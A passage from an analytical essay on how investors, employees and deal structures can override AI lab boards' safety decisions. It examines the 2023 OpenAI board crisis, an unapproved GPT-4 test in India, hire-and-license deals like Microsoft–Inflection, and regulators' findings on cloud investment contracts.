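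By Saturday investors were trying to reverse the decision. Forbes reported that they hoped to make the board's position untenable through a revolt by senior researchers, a lawsuit, and Microsoft withholding cloud credits. Other news reports that weekend suggested that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion from the latest deal and that much of the rest was due as computing power. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that within 24 hours of the removal Microsoft had a plan to absorb OpenAI's top executives and much of its staff.

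Altman spent part of Sunday at OpenAI's offices negotiating his return. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. A few hours later Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and then resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Platformer reported that by mid-afternoon more than 95% of the staff had signed, including Sutskever, who apologised for his part in the removal. Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* gives a slightly lower, rounded count of 700 out of 770.

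Late on Tuesday, California time, the board gave way and reinstated Altman as chief executive, though without a board seat at first. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. The nonprofit kept all its formal powers. Microsoft soon obtained a non-voting board seat, which it gave up in 2024.

### Which lever mattered

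In the bargaining model, b is the value to the board of keeping Altman out, and d is the loss a threat could inflict on OpenAI. L is what the party making the threat lost from Altman's absence, and c is what it would lose by carrying out the threat.

| Lever | What is known to have happened | Quantity it moved |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's job offers | Nadella announced jobs for Altman and Brockman, and the staff reported an offer to everyone | Lowered b, because the work could continue under Altman |
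| The employees' letter | Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave | Lowered b further and raised d |
| The pending share sale | Employees risked losing a chance to sell shares at a high price | Raised L for the employees |
| Undelivered cloud credits | Investors hoped that Microsoft would withhold them | Would have raised d |
| Threatened lawsuits | Some investors reportedly explored legal action | Raised d, probably by little |

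The two levers that would have raised d directly, withholding cloud credits and suing the board, seem to have mattered least. Forbes described withholding the credits as something other investors hoped Microsoft would do, which is weaker evidence than a threat from Microsoft itself. Cutting off OpenAI would also have been expensive for Microsoft, since its own customers relied on the same models. Courthouse News reports that Nadella tried to reassure those customers that service would continue. The directors may still have worried about the credits, as any board that relied on a single supplier would. Investors would have struggled to show in court that the board had broken a duty to them, because they had put their money into a company whose rules placed the mission ahead of their returns.

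Threats to OpenAI's survival may also have swayed these directors less than most. The employees' letter accused them of telling managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A director who believes this assigns d a low value and can resist threats to the company's money and computing power that would sway an ordinary board.

But that belief gave the directors no defense against Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff. If OpenAI had closed and its researchers had scattered, the directors could at least have believed that a dangerous project had slowed down. If the researchers moved to Microsoft together, the project would continue under the man the board had just dismissed, and the nonprofit would have no power over it.

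Suppose the directors value keeping Altman out at 6 and having the work under a nonprofit's control at 4. If 90% of the work moves to Microsoft with Altman in charge, they gain a tenth of the first benefit, or 0.6, and lose nine tenths of the second, or 3.6. They are 3 worse off than if they had reinstated him, before counting any loss of money or computing power. The figures are invented, but any board that cared much about who controlled the technology would have faced the same problem.

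Microsoft's offer was also unusually credible because hiring the two men would have benefited Microsoft even if the board had not changed its decision. Courthouse News reports that Nadella wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from founding a new company or joining Google or xAI.

How much Microsoft wanted the staff to come is less certain. On the Monday, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would still have the people, the computing power and everything else it needed. The American Bazaar (2026) quotes his 2026 testimony that he was "very worried" employees would leave en masse, which would have been bad for OpenAI and "obviously bad for Microsoft". The later statement is probably closer to what he thought, because a negotiator has good reason to make his alternatives sound better than they are. But he also had a reason to sound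 worried in court. Musk was accusing Microsoft of helping OpenAI's leaders to betray a charity, and a worried partner makes a better impression on a jury than a company preparing to take over the staff.

Microsoft had no votes on OpenAI's board, but it was in a strong position. Nadella seems to have preferred a working OpenAI with Altman in charge, and to have had an acceptable alternative ready.

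### What the signatures meant

Microsoft's offer would have achieved little if OpenAI's employees had wanted to stay. Microsoft had planned to hire two executives, but the employees' letter made it plausible that the whole company would move there.

Many of them had a lot of money at stake. Outside investors were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Without the chief executive, the shares might have sold for less, or not at all, and staff could not sell them on a stock market instead. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, quotes a CNBC report that in at least two of the sales OpenAI organised, current employees could sell up to $10 million of shares and former employees only $2 million.

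These rules gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back, but they made resigning expensive. In the model's terms, both L and c were high. Microsoft's chief technology officer reduced c on the Tuesday by promising to match the pay of anyone who joined Microsoft. It isn't clear whether the promise covered the full value of their OpenAI shares.

Employees gave up much less by signing the letter than by leaving. Someone who signed on Monday lost nothing unless the board held out and colleagues began to leave, and refusing may have had drawbacks of its own. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later said there was pressure to sign. He agreed that the directors should resign, but he objected to details of the letter and didn't sign it. Thezvi concludes that we can't tell from the signatures how many employees believed what they had signed.

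However, the threat could succeed even if the directors doubted some of the signatures. In the earlier example, the board gave way once more than half of the work would continue elsewhere. If 95% of the staff sign and 40% of the signatories are bluffing, 57% of the staff still leave, which is enough if they do a typical share of the work.

It is harder to establish how much the money mattered. Altman was popular, many employees thought the removal had been reckless, and the directors had given them no reason to think otherwise. Each of these could explain why an employee signed, even if shares played no part. The case for financial pressure would be stronger if employees with few shares had signed less often, but nearly everyone signed, so any such difference could only be small.

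### The board's silence

A fuller explanation might have persuaded some employees to stay. thezvi's *OpenAI #12* summarises the most detailed account of why the board didn't give one, by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Much of the board's evidence against Altman had come from Murati. The directors were counting on her support and felt they could not reveal her role, so they said little to anyone. They didn't explain the decision even to Murati when they asked her to take over, and within days she had turned against them.

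The directors' silence also made it easier for Microsoft to treat the dispute as a failure of management. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them, suspected "jealousies", and thought the affair was "amateur city". With the board silent, OpenAI's executives offered their own explanations, most of them favourable to Altman.

Platformer argued at the time that the board could never have won, even with better communication. Thezvi thinks OpenAI could have carried on under someone else if Altman had not been willing to threaten its existence. Two insiders' behaviour offers some evidence on each side. Murati had supplied many of the complaints but did not know why the board had acted on them when it did, and a proper explanation might well have kept her on its side. Sutskever knew the reasons as well as anyone and had voted for the removal, but he changed sides once the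 company appeared to be falling apart. The board's silence therefore probably lost it some support, but an explanation would not have removed the threat of a mass departure.

The directors do not seem to have foreseen that threat. A review by the law firm WilmerHale for the new board found that they had expected the removal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not anticipated that it would destabilise the company. If they had worked through the board's outside options beforehand, they might have looked for a successor and spoken to Microsoft before acting, or they might have decided not to attempt the removal.

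### Microsoft and the choice of new directors

Messages disclosed at the trial show that Microsoft took part in discussions about who should replace the old board. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former director of Amazon. According to GeekWire, he explained that both had ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom OpenAI later appointed to its board.

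Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. Formally, that is correct, since Microsoft had no right to nominate or veto anyone. It is harder to know how free OpenAI felt to ignore its main supplier in the same week that Microsoft had offered to hire its staff. The evidence shows that Microsoft expressed preferences and that the outcome was consistent with them, but not that Greene or Gordon would otherwise have joined. The objection Nadella described was about competition, not about how cautious either candidate might have been.

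### Was the removal a safety decision?

Removing a chief executive counts as a safety decision only if the directors do it because of possible harm. Several people with knowledge of the decision said at the time that this was not the reason. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff on Saturday that the removal was not a response to anything in OpenAI's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". Shear, whom the board had hired, wrote that it had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". But at a staff meeting, Sutskever described the removal as necessary to make sure that OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity.

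WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024, but OpenAI published only a summary, which outsiders can't check against the full report. According to the summary, the board removed Altman because their relationship had broken down and trust had been lost, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. WilmerHale's client was a committee of the new board, which had an interest in settling the dispute. Still, the summary's account of the motive agrees fairly well with what the former directors have said.

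Toner gave her version in a podcast interview in May 2024 and again in video testimony at the 2026 trial. She testified that the removal resulted from a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty and candour, rather than any single act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, in The Verge). Sutskever had come to her first with serious concerns. He testified that he had been thinking about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's recorded testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite".

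KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not need to decide whether the old board had been justified, and the verdict does not settle whose account is right. The testimony is still valuable because witnesses gave it under oath and opposing lawyers could challenge it.

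Hagey's account lists the complaints in more detail, and they are a mixture.

- Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley had never said.
- He had not told the board that he personally owned OpenAI's investment fund, worth $175 million according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.
- He told directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Toner found that it had approved only one.
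- He told Murati that the legal department had excused a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, from the same review. OpenAI's chief lawyer denied having said so.

Only the last two concern safety, and both are about whether anyone had checked a model before release. Toner also said in her podcast interview that the board had received inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it basically impossible for the board to know how well they were working.

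Thezvi attributes the dismissal to ordinary misconduct by a chief executive and argues that Altman's allies invented the story of a revolt by people worried about AI safety. Fried and Reiter write that the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". No director has described a dispute over a particular model that the board wanted to delay and Altman wanted to release. But the two positions are closer than they look, because a board that is supposed to stop unsafe releases must be able to believe what its chief executive tells it about safety reviews. Daily Journal reports Toner's testimony that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. The board had what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority over almost everything, but it had very little information and dismissed the person who controlled most of the information.

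The removal is therefore best described as a decision about the board's oversight, including its oversight of safety. It might have happened even without the complaints about reviews. Thezvi thinks the false statement about McCauley was sufficient grounds by itself.

This limits what we can learn from the episode about a delayed release. It is strong evidence that a supplier and the staff can reverse a board's choice of chief executive without having any votes. But a board that postponed a model because of an alarming test result could show that result to its employees, some of whom might have produced it themselves. Far fewer people might threaten to leave over such a delay than over the unexplained dismissal of a popular leader.

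### The GPT-4 test in India

An earlier episode involved a safety process more directly. In a document for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described its joint deployment safety board with OpenAI, whose procedures it dated to 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in another product. Their teams documented the risks they had found and the tests they had run, and Microsoft later separately reviewed the finished product.

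In late 2022, some users in India were talking to a chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that called itself Sydney. Fortune (2023) found a complaint on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, from a user who said the chatbot had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune couldn't verify the chatbot's replies, but they resembled the ones that alarmed American journalists three months later. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models".

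Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more serious allegation to the New York Times in June 2024. He said he had been told that Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. By his account, the safety board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, but did nothing to stop a wider launch. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

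Microsoft later changed its account. Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper citing a New Yorker investigation, reports that the company confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The central fact in Kokotajlo's allegation is therefore no longer in dispute.

The accounts from Kokotajlo, Hagey and The New Yorker agree that the test lacked approval, though they may share some sources. Shaw's original denial adds some support, because the only review he mentioned preceded the release in early 2023, and the test took place before that. His reference to a "predecessor" leaves some doubt about which body should have approved the test in 2022, although according to Microsoft's own document, the joint procedures were in place by then.

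Altman's role is much less clear. Thezvi writes that he "allowed" the test. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft ran the test even though OpenAI had reportedly advised against it, and did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. The accounts agree only that Altman failed to inform his board. McCauley heard about the test informally after a board meeting where Altman had not mentioned it.

If OpenAI did advise against the test, Microsoft changed a safety decision without pressuring anyone. It had a copy of the model, its own computers and a search engine with millions of users, so it could start the test and leave others to object afterwards. The bargaining model explains little of this, because Microsoft did not need the board to yield. A right to approve a model's use is weak protection if the company that needs the approval already has the model and nobody else can see what that company is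 running.

OpenAI could have refused Microsoft access to later models, or insisted on a halt until the safety board had finished its work. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting GPT-4 into Bing too quickly, according to Business Standard's summary, *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, two weeks after announcing its latest investment in OpenAI. The timing would have made a confrontation awkward for OpenAI, but the safety board may also have let the launch proceed because, as Shaw maintained, reviewers had by then approved it.

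## Hiring a lab's staff instead of buying the company

In March 2024, four months after offering jobs to OpenAI's employees, Microsoft hired almost the whole staff of another AI developer, Inflection, and paid for a licence to its technology without buying the company. Lawyers call such transactions "reverse acquihires" or "pracquisitions", but "hire-and-license deal" describes them better. Microsoft did at Inflection roughly what it had only offered to do at OpenAI, except that Inflection agreed to it.

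### What Microsoft took from Inflection

Inflection made Pi, a chatbot meant to be a sympathetic companion. According to Fridman (2026), in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, the company had raised more than $1.5 billion, some of it from Microsoft, and was worth over $4 billion a year after its founding. But it had failed to build up a lasting base of users. That is one finding of the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that contains the fullest public account of the deal. The deal had several parts:

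- Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees, and nearly all of the roughly 70 accepted. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman became head of a new division, Microsoft AI, and co-founder Karén Simonyan its chief scientist.
- Inflection gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to its technology, so it could still license the same technology to others.
- Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims against Microsoft over the hiring.
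- Microsoft enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection and loosened the conditions on it.
- Some of the engineers who had moved to Microsoft would help Inflection to run its systems for a while.

Microsoft also took on computing clusters. The CMA removed the prices from its published decision, but Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* puts the licence at $620 million and the waiver of claims at about $30 million.

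Inflection used the licence fee to repay investors. Hu and Varghese of Reuters reported that several of them would get 1.5 times their money. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes a later estimate of 1.5 times for the first round of $225 million and 1.1 times for the second round of $1.3 billion. That comes to almost $1.8 billion, far more than Microsoft's $650 million. Either Inflection had a lot of unspent money, or some investors received less than these figures suggest. Verdict reported that Inflection was also trying to offload some of its computing power.

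Inflection's directors lost none of their formal powers. The company still owned Pi and its models, appointed a new chief executive on the day of the announcement, and turned to selling AI to businesses. But it needed help from people who now worked for Microsoft to keep its systems running, and five months later it limited free use of Pi to save computing power. The directors could still have delayed Inflection's next model, but the people who would have built it no longer worked there.

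Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024) notes that Inflection promised at a White House event in July 2023 to adopt transparency and security measures. Those promises bound the company but not the employees who left it. The resulting gap in coverage may have been small, because Microsoft had made promises at the same event. Nothing public shows what happened to Inflection's safety staff or internal policies.

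There is no sign that a dispute over safety led to Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Suleyman's team wanted to continue its consumer work with more resources, and Inflection was struggling to compete. The parties' letter of intent is dated 1 March, and Microsoft announced the hiring only 18 days later, on 19 March.

### Why shareholders did not have to approve it

A merger normally needs shareholder approval, and investors in start-ups usually add their own protections to the company's charter. If the company merges or sells nearly all its assets, a typical clause requires it to pay investors in an agreed order before anyone else gets the proceeds. The clause often also covers an *exclusive* licence of nearly all the assets, since a company that grants one has little left to sell.

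A hire-and-license deal can avoid each of these triggers. The start-up does not merge with another company, and its shareholders keep their shares. The licence is non-exclusive, so the start-up formally keeps its assets. The staff resign individually, which they are entitled to do without shareholder approval.

Hiring a lab's staff instead of buying the company can move a great deal of money from investors to employees. Suppose a buyer will spend $2 billion on a start-up in which investors own 60% and employees 40%. In a merger, the investors get $1.2 billion. If the buyer instead splits the same $2 billion into $700 million for a licence and $1.3 billion for the people it hires, the investors get at most $700 million.

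These deals probably include a licence because investors could sue. Hutchinson describes the licence fee as a way to buy off claims that directors and founders had failed in their duties to shareholders. In older acquihires, the buyer purchased the whole company even if it wanted only the engineers, partly because founders cared about their reputation with investors. Inflection's shareholders did not vote on a merger, but Microsoft made its job offers conditional on their signing a waiver and paid for their signatures.

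Better drafting could restore some of the investors' control. The Supreme Court of Delaware (2022) enforced a charter that required one class of shareholders to approve any "sale, lease or other disposition" of substantially all of a company's assets or intellectual property. That case didn't involve a mass resignation, so it is uncertain whether such wording would cover a non-exclusive licence. EquityZen, a company that trades in start-up shares, describes newer clauses that expressly cover a licence combined with a mass transfer of staff, or that give investors a veto if executives receive too much of the money. It is unclear how common these clauses are.

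These clauses protect investors' money, and would protect a safety board only incidentally. An investor with such a veto could block another company from hiring away the lab's staff, or could approve the deal if the price were high enough. Trustees who own no shares have no claim to a payout, so the hiring company has less reason to seek their consent unless the licence requires it.

### Later deals

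Amazon made a similar deal with the start-up Adept in June 2024, and Google, Meta and Nvidia have since made deals with versions of the same structure. The table compares the Inflection deal with four of the larger ones.

| Deal | Payment | Who moved | What was licensed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Nearly all of about 70 staff | Models and related technology | Pi and a new business selling to companies |
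| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer and several other key staff | Chatbot technology | An independent chatbot company |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | AI coding technology | The product and most of the staff, which the start-up Cognition bought within days |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | About $20 billion | The chief executive, the president and about 90% of staff | Designs for chips that run AI models | A cloud business worth $3.5 billion in August 2026 |
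| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | Job offers to 109 staff | Software for building AI models | A company still run by its three founders |

Google seems to have wanted Character.AI's people much more than its technology. Hutchinson cites a Wall Street Journal report that AI staff at Google didn't know what the company would do with the technology it had licensed.

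Groq's shareholders did much better than Inflection's, or than Adept's, who only got their money back. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that Groq's shareholders would be paid based on a $20 billion price, with about 85% of the money up front, although no shares changed hands. Kitson's *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion. Groq's previous valuation was about $7 billion.

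Poolside differs from the other cases because its founders stayed. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, quotes a letter to investors in which the company insists that the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". Poolside plans to pass the whole $6 billion licence fee to investors by the end of 2027, which gives them little reason to resist the deal.

No public evidence shows that the Windsurf, Groq, Poolside or Character.AI deals changed any safety team, policy or commitment. Character.AI is a less certain case because it later tightened its rules for teenagers, but families had sued it over harm to children, and those lawsuits are a more obvious cause than the loss of its founders. Groq had fewer safety decisions of its own to make because it makes chips and runs other developers' models.

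The Federation of American Scientists argues that deals of this kind reduce safety when regulators don't examine them, because customers end up with less choice of technology. A more direct danger is that the hiring company could take a lab's model builders and leave behind the people who test the models, with no merger agreement requiring it to continue the testers' work. Evidence on this would be easy to collect from employment records, but nobody seems to have published any.

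### Can a team be a business?

If hiring a team amounts to buying a business, competition authorities can review the hiring and perhaps stop it. UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. It defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, so an enterprise doesn't have to be a company.

Microsoft argued that it had hired individuals on the open labour market. It said that each employee had chosen to resign, that no offer depended on how many others accepted, and that Inflection still controlled its products and technology. The CMA looked at the substance of the deal and concluded that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting people and buying assets separately, because the team arrived with shared projects, priorities and ways of working and could start on Microsoft's products immediately. The team was also continuing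 at least Inflection's consumer work. In the CMA's view, the core team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence.

The CMA's guidance already said that a transfer of employees might be enough, but the law firm Weil notes that the authority had not previously considered an acqui-hire of this kind.

The CMA then approved the deal because Pi had too few users to put much competitive pressure on Microsoft or anyone else. By the CMA's count, Microsoft and Inflection together received 60–70% of UK visits to a selection of chatbots, but only because it included ChatGPT in Microsoft's share. Pi accounted for at most five percentage points. A review like this offers little protection to a safety-minded board, because it considers competition and not what the staff would do for their new employer. A similar deal involving a small lab with excellent safety practices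 and few customers would be easy to approve.

US authorities have been slower to classify these deals. Companies must notify the government before acquiring shares or assets above a certain size, but Microsoft and Inflection filed nothing. Fridman argues that they should have, because know-how and business information are assets too. She proposes that regulators consider the price, how many people move, and whether the hirer takes over the start-up's former work. The Federal Trade Commission opened investigations into the Inflection and Adept deals in 2024, but Hutchinson writes that both appear to have stalled after the change of administration.

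Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia in March that its Groq deal "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny". In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department was examining whether Nvidia had designed the deal to avoid review. 许's Chinese-language summary of the New York Times's reporting, *规避反垄断审查？*, adds that the inquiry began soon after the deal and included a formal demand for information. Nvidia could face a fine, but the department is not expected to undo the deal and may find that Nvidia did nothing wrong.

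A duty to notify would matter to a safety board mainly because of the delay it would impose. The usual waiting period in the US is 30 days, while OpenAI's board gave way after four. With a month, directors could explain their decision to the staff, look for money elsewhere and make counter-offers.

### When staff will leave

An employee who resigns usually keeps vested shares, meaning those already fully earned. The employee loses unvested shares, so a new employer has to replace them or offer something better. The value of the shares also depends on what the other employees do.

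A researcher might hold unvested shares worth $4 million if the lab stays intact and $0.5 million if most of the staff leave. Another company might then offer the researcher the same salary and a $2 million bonus.

| What colleagues do | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most stay | $4 million | $2 million | Stay |
| Most leave | $0.5 million | $2 million | Leave |

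Employees don't want to be the first or the last to leave a lab. If a respected founder announces a move, they may expect their colleagues to follow, which makes leaving the better choice for each of them. Fridman quotes a venture capitalist who says employees now have to work out if "I am on Noah's Ark or am I on the Titanic". Their worry is reasonable, since employees with unvested options often get nothing when a founder is hired away, according to the investment firm Founder Collective's *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*.

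A richer hirer does not have to rely on such expectations, because it can replace everyone's unvested shares in full. This would cost $280 million for 70 people but $12 billion for 3,000, which is the main reason the staff of a large lab with valuable shares are harder to hire away than Inflection's were. Size protects a lab less if its work depends on a few people. If 20 researchers out of 3,000 are indispensable, replacing their shares would cost only $80 million, and Google's payment for Character.AI suggests that a hirer may pay much more than that for the people it most wants.

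Vested shares give a lab only limited protection against losing its staff. A mass departure would reduce the shares' value, but a single resignation hardly would, so most employees have little reason to stay to preserve it. The hiring company can also compensate employees through the licence fee, part of which may go to those who own shares.

Staff who care about a mission may turn down more money, depending on what they care about. Inflection's employees had joined to build a personal AI for consumers, and Microsoft offered them a better-funded place to do it, so their sense of mission probably made them easier to hire. Employees who believe in their lab's safety policy, and doubt that the hirer would keep it, are much harder to hire away. If the researcher in the example would give up $3 million to avoid working for this hirer, the $2 million bonus is too small even if everyone else leaves.

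The hirer also needs enough computing power for the new staff to continue their work, which rules out most companies. And the staff must be able to use their knowledge at the new company. The CMA found that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without the team that develops it, so the employees' knowledge may soon be worth more than the models they leave behind.

All five companies in the table signed the deals that took their staff. A board that wanted to protect a safety decision could refuse to sign, which would considerably weaken the threat. Employees could still leave, because California, where many AI developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. But they could not take the code or model weights, their new employer might be sued over trade secrets, and shareholders would receive no licence fee. Microsoft told the CMA that it had wanted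 the Inflection licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking litigation.

An investor that already has a licence to a lab's models doesn't need the board's approval to use them after hiring the lab's staff. Microsoft had such a licence from OpenAI in 2023. A lab that licenses its models to a large investor therefore hands over in advance much of what its board could otherwise withhold in a dispute.

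## What competition authorities found in the investment contracts

Investors rarely publish their contracts with AI developers, but competition authorities can demand to see them. Authorities in the US and the UK have examined Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's contracts with Anthropic. Their findings cover the contracts as they stood in 2024 and early 2025, and the companies have since changed some of the terms.

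### How the US regulator obtained its evidence

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over their partnership agreements and related internal documents. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a study without pursuing a case. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and FTC staff described it in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

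The study covers three partnerships. According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. All three investors also sold computing power to the developer and built AI models of their own.

In its orders, the FTC asked how much each investor influenced product launches, access to products and hiring. Those questions cover many possible safety decisions, although none mentions safety. The published answers are hard to use because the FTC has to protect confidential business information. Its staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contains a term, and they blacked out names, numbers and some whole sentences. In one place they wrote that an investor had input into something but blacked out what it was. Readers usually can't tell whether a term applied to OpenAI or to Anthropic.

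### What each right can reach

The table lists the rights that the staff describe and adds consent rights from the UK authority's decision on OpenAI. The links to safety decisions are inferences from the terms.

| Right | Safety decisions it could affect | What the investor still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and a share of revenue | None directly, though the investor has a reason to oppose a delay | Vote, if the shares are non-voting |
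| Consultation and advance notice | Release timing or a change of leadership, if the investor hears early enough to object | Block the decision |
| Consent | Whatever the contract lists, such as sharing a model with another company | Order the developer to release a model |
| Board seat or observer seat | Any decision the board takes, though an observer only hears about it | Outvote the other directors |
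| Exclusivity or equal treatment | Choice of supplier, and the order in which customers get a model | Obtain a release when the developer withholds the model from everyone |
| Required spending on the investor's cloud | Choice of supplier | Decide what the developer runs on the computers |
| Access to models and methods | Who uses a model, and with what safeguards | Make the developer build the next one |
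| Access to confidential information | Whether a competitor learns of a problem or a delay | Change the decision without some other form of pressure |

The contract term most clearly linked to a safety decision concerns release timing. In at least one partnership, the models the developer offered on its investor's cloud had to match those it sold directly. The staff conclude that the developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on the investor's cloud. One investor described simultaneous release as its "core ask" in an internal document.

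A developer might want to offer a model to its own users for four weeks and watch for misuse before letting cloud customers build products on it. The equal-treatment term would prevent this, because the developer would have to launch in both places at once or withhold the model from everyone. An exception for safety testing would solve the problem, but the published text doesn't show whether the contract had one. The term could also delay a release if the investor's platform wasn't ready.

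Consultation rights are weaker. At least one partnership allowed the investor's executives to advise the developer, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. The FTC staff found that some investors had used such rights more than others. Notice may be more useful to an investor than the right to give advice, because an investor that hears of a delay two weeks early has time to prepare a job offer or find a reason to withhold chips. Notice isn't essential, though, since Microsoft had almost no warning of Sam Altman's removal in November 2023 and still had an offer ready within days.

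The staff also mention a link between the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI that did not depend on an observer seat. The investor Reid Hoffman sat on both boards for more than three years, until 2023. As a full director of OpenAI, he could vote on anything, including the appointment of the chief executive. The published study does not suggest that he voted in Microsoft's interest, but a list of Microsoft's contractual rights would not show the connection.

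### Spending commitments and the cost of a threat

The developers had promised to spend much of their investors' money on the investors' own cloud services. According to press reports, Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon over five years and at least $3 billion with Google. Such a commitment doesn't restrict how the developer uses the computers, so the developer can delay a model and still meet the commitment if it can afford the spending without revenue from the launch.

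One investor noted internally that it risked little by building computers for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the partner ran out of money. As argued earlier, a cloud company that cuts off a lab loses a large customer. But in 2024 both Microsoft and Amazon said they had too little AI computing capacity to meet demand, so either could probably have found another buyer. In the bargaining model, a chip shortage lowers c, the investor's cost of carrying out a threat, and raises d, the lab's loss, because the lab will struggle to find chips elsewhere.

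Moving to another supplier takes time even when chips are available. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and a note in its public code suggests that it was still doing so 17 months later, though a single note is weak evidence about a whole company's systems. The staff also point out that Amazon's and Google's own chips are available only on their clouds, and that a developer would have to rewrite some of its software to use different chips. If switching takes a year, it is little help to a board that must respond to a threat within a week.

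### What the investors could see and copy

Several contracts gave investors access to models, training methods or source code, and some also gave them a right to test or sell the technology. In at least one partnership, employees of one company were placed inside the other, and a respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One investor planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the investor's own model was competitive.

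A developer can refuse to publish a technique that makes models more dangerous, but it may still have to give the technique to an investor that builds rival models and makes its own decisions about safeguards. A right of approval may offer little protection once the investor has the technique, as with the GPT-4 test in India. The public versions of these contracts don't show whether investors had to follow the developers' safety rules when they used the technology.

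Investors also received customer numbers, weekly revenue figures and forecasts of computing needs. One investor described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". A lab that orders chips for a May launch and then asks to postpone delivery reveals the delay to its investor, whatever it tells the public. If a safety problem caused the delay, explaining it frankly to the investor may also disclose it to a competitor.

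The staff warn that their study is not a legal or economic analysis of the partnerships. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication but objected to the chapter on possible effects on competition, because he considered the study too short and narrow to support predictions. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. Their objection covers the passages on switching suppliers but not the description of the contracts' terms, which is more useful for understanding safety decisions.

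### Influence and control in UK law

The UK authority, the CMA, recognises three levels of control. Legal control normally comes from a majority of votes. De facto control is the ability to determine a company's policy without such a majority. Material influence, the lowest level, is the ability to affect that policy significantly, for instance by vetoing proposals. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims.

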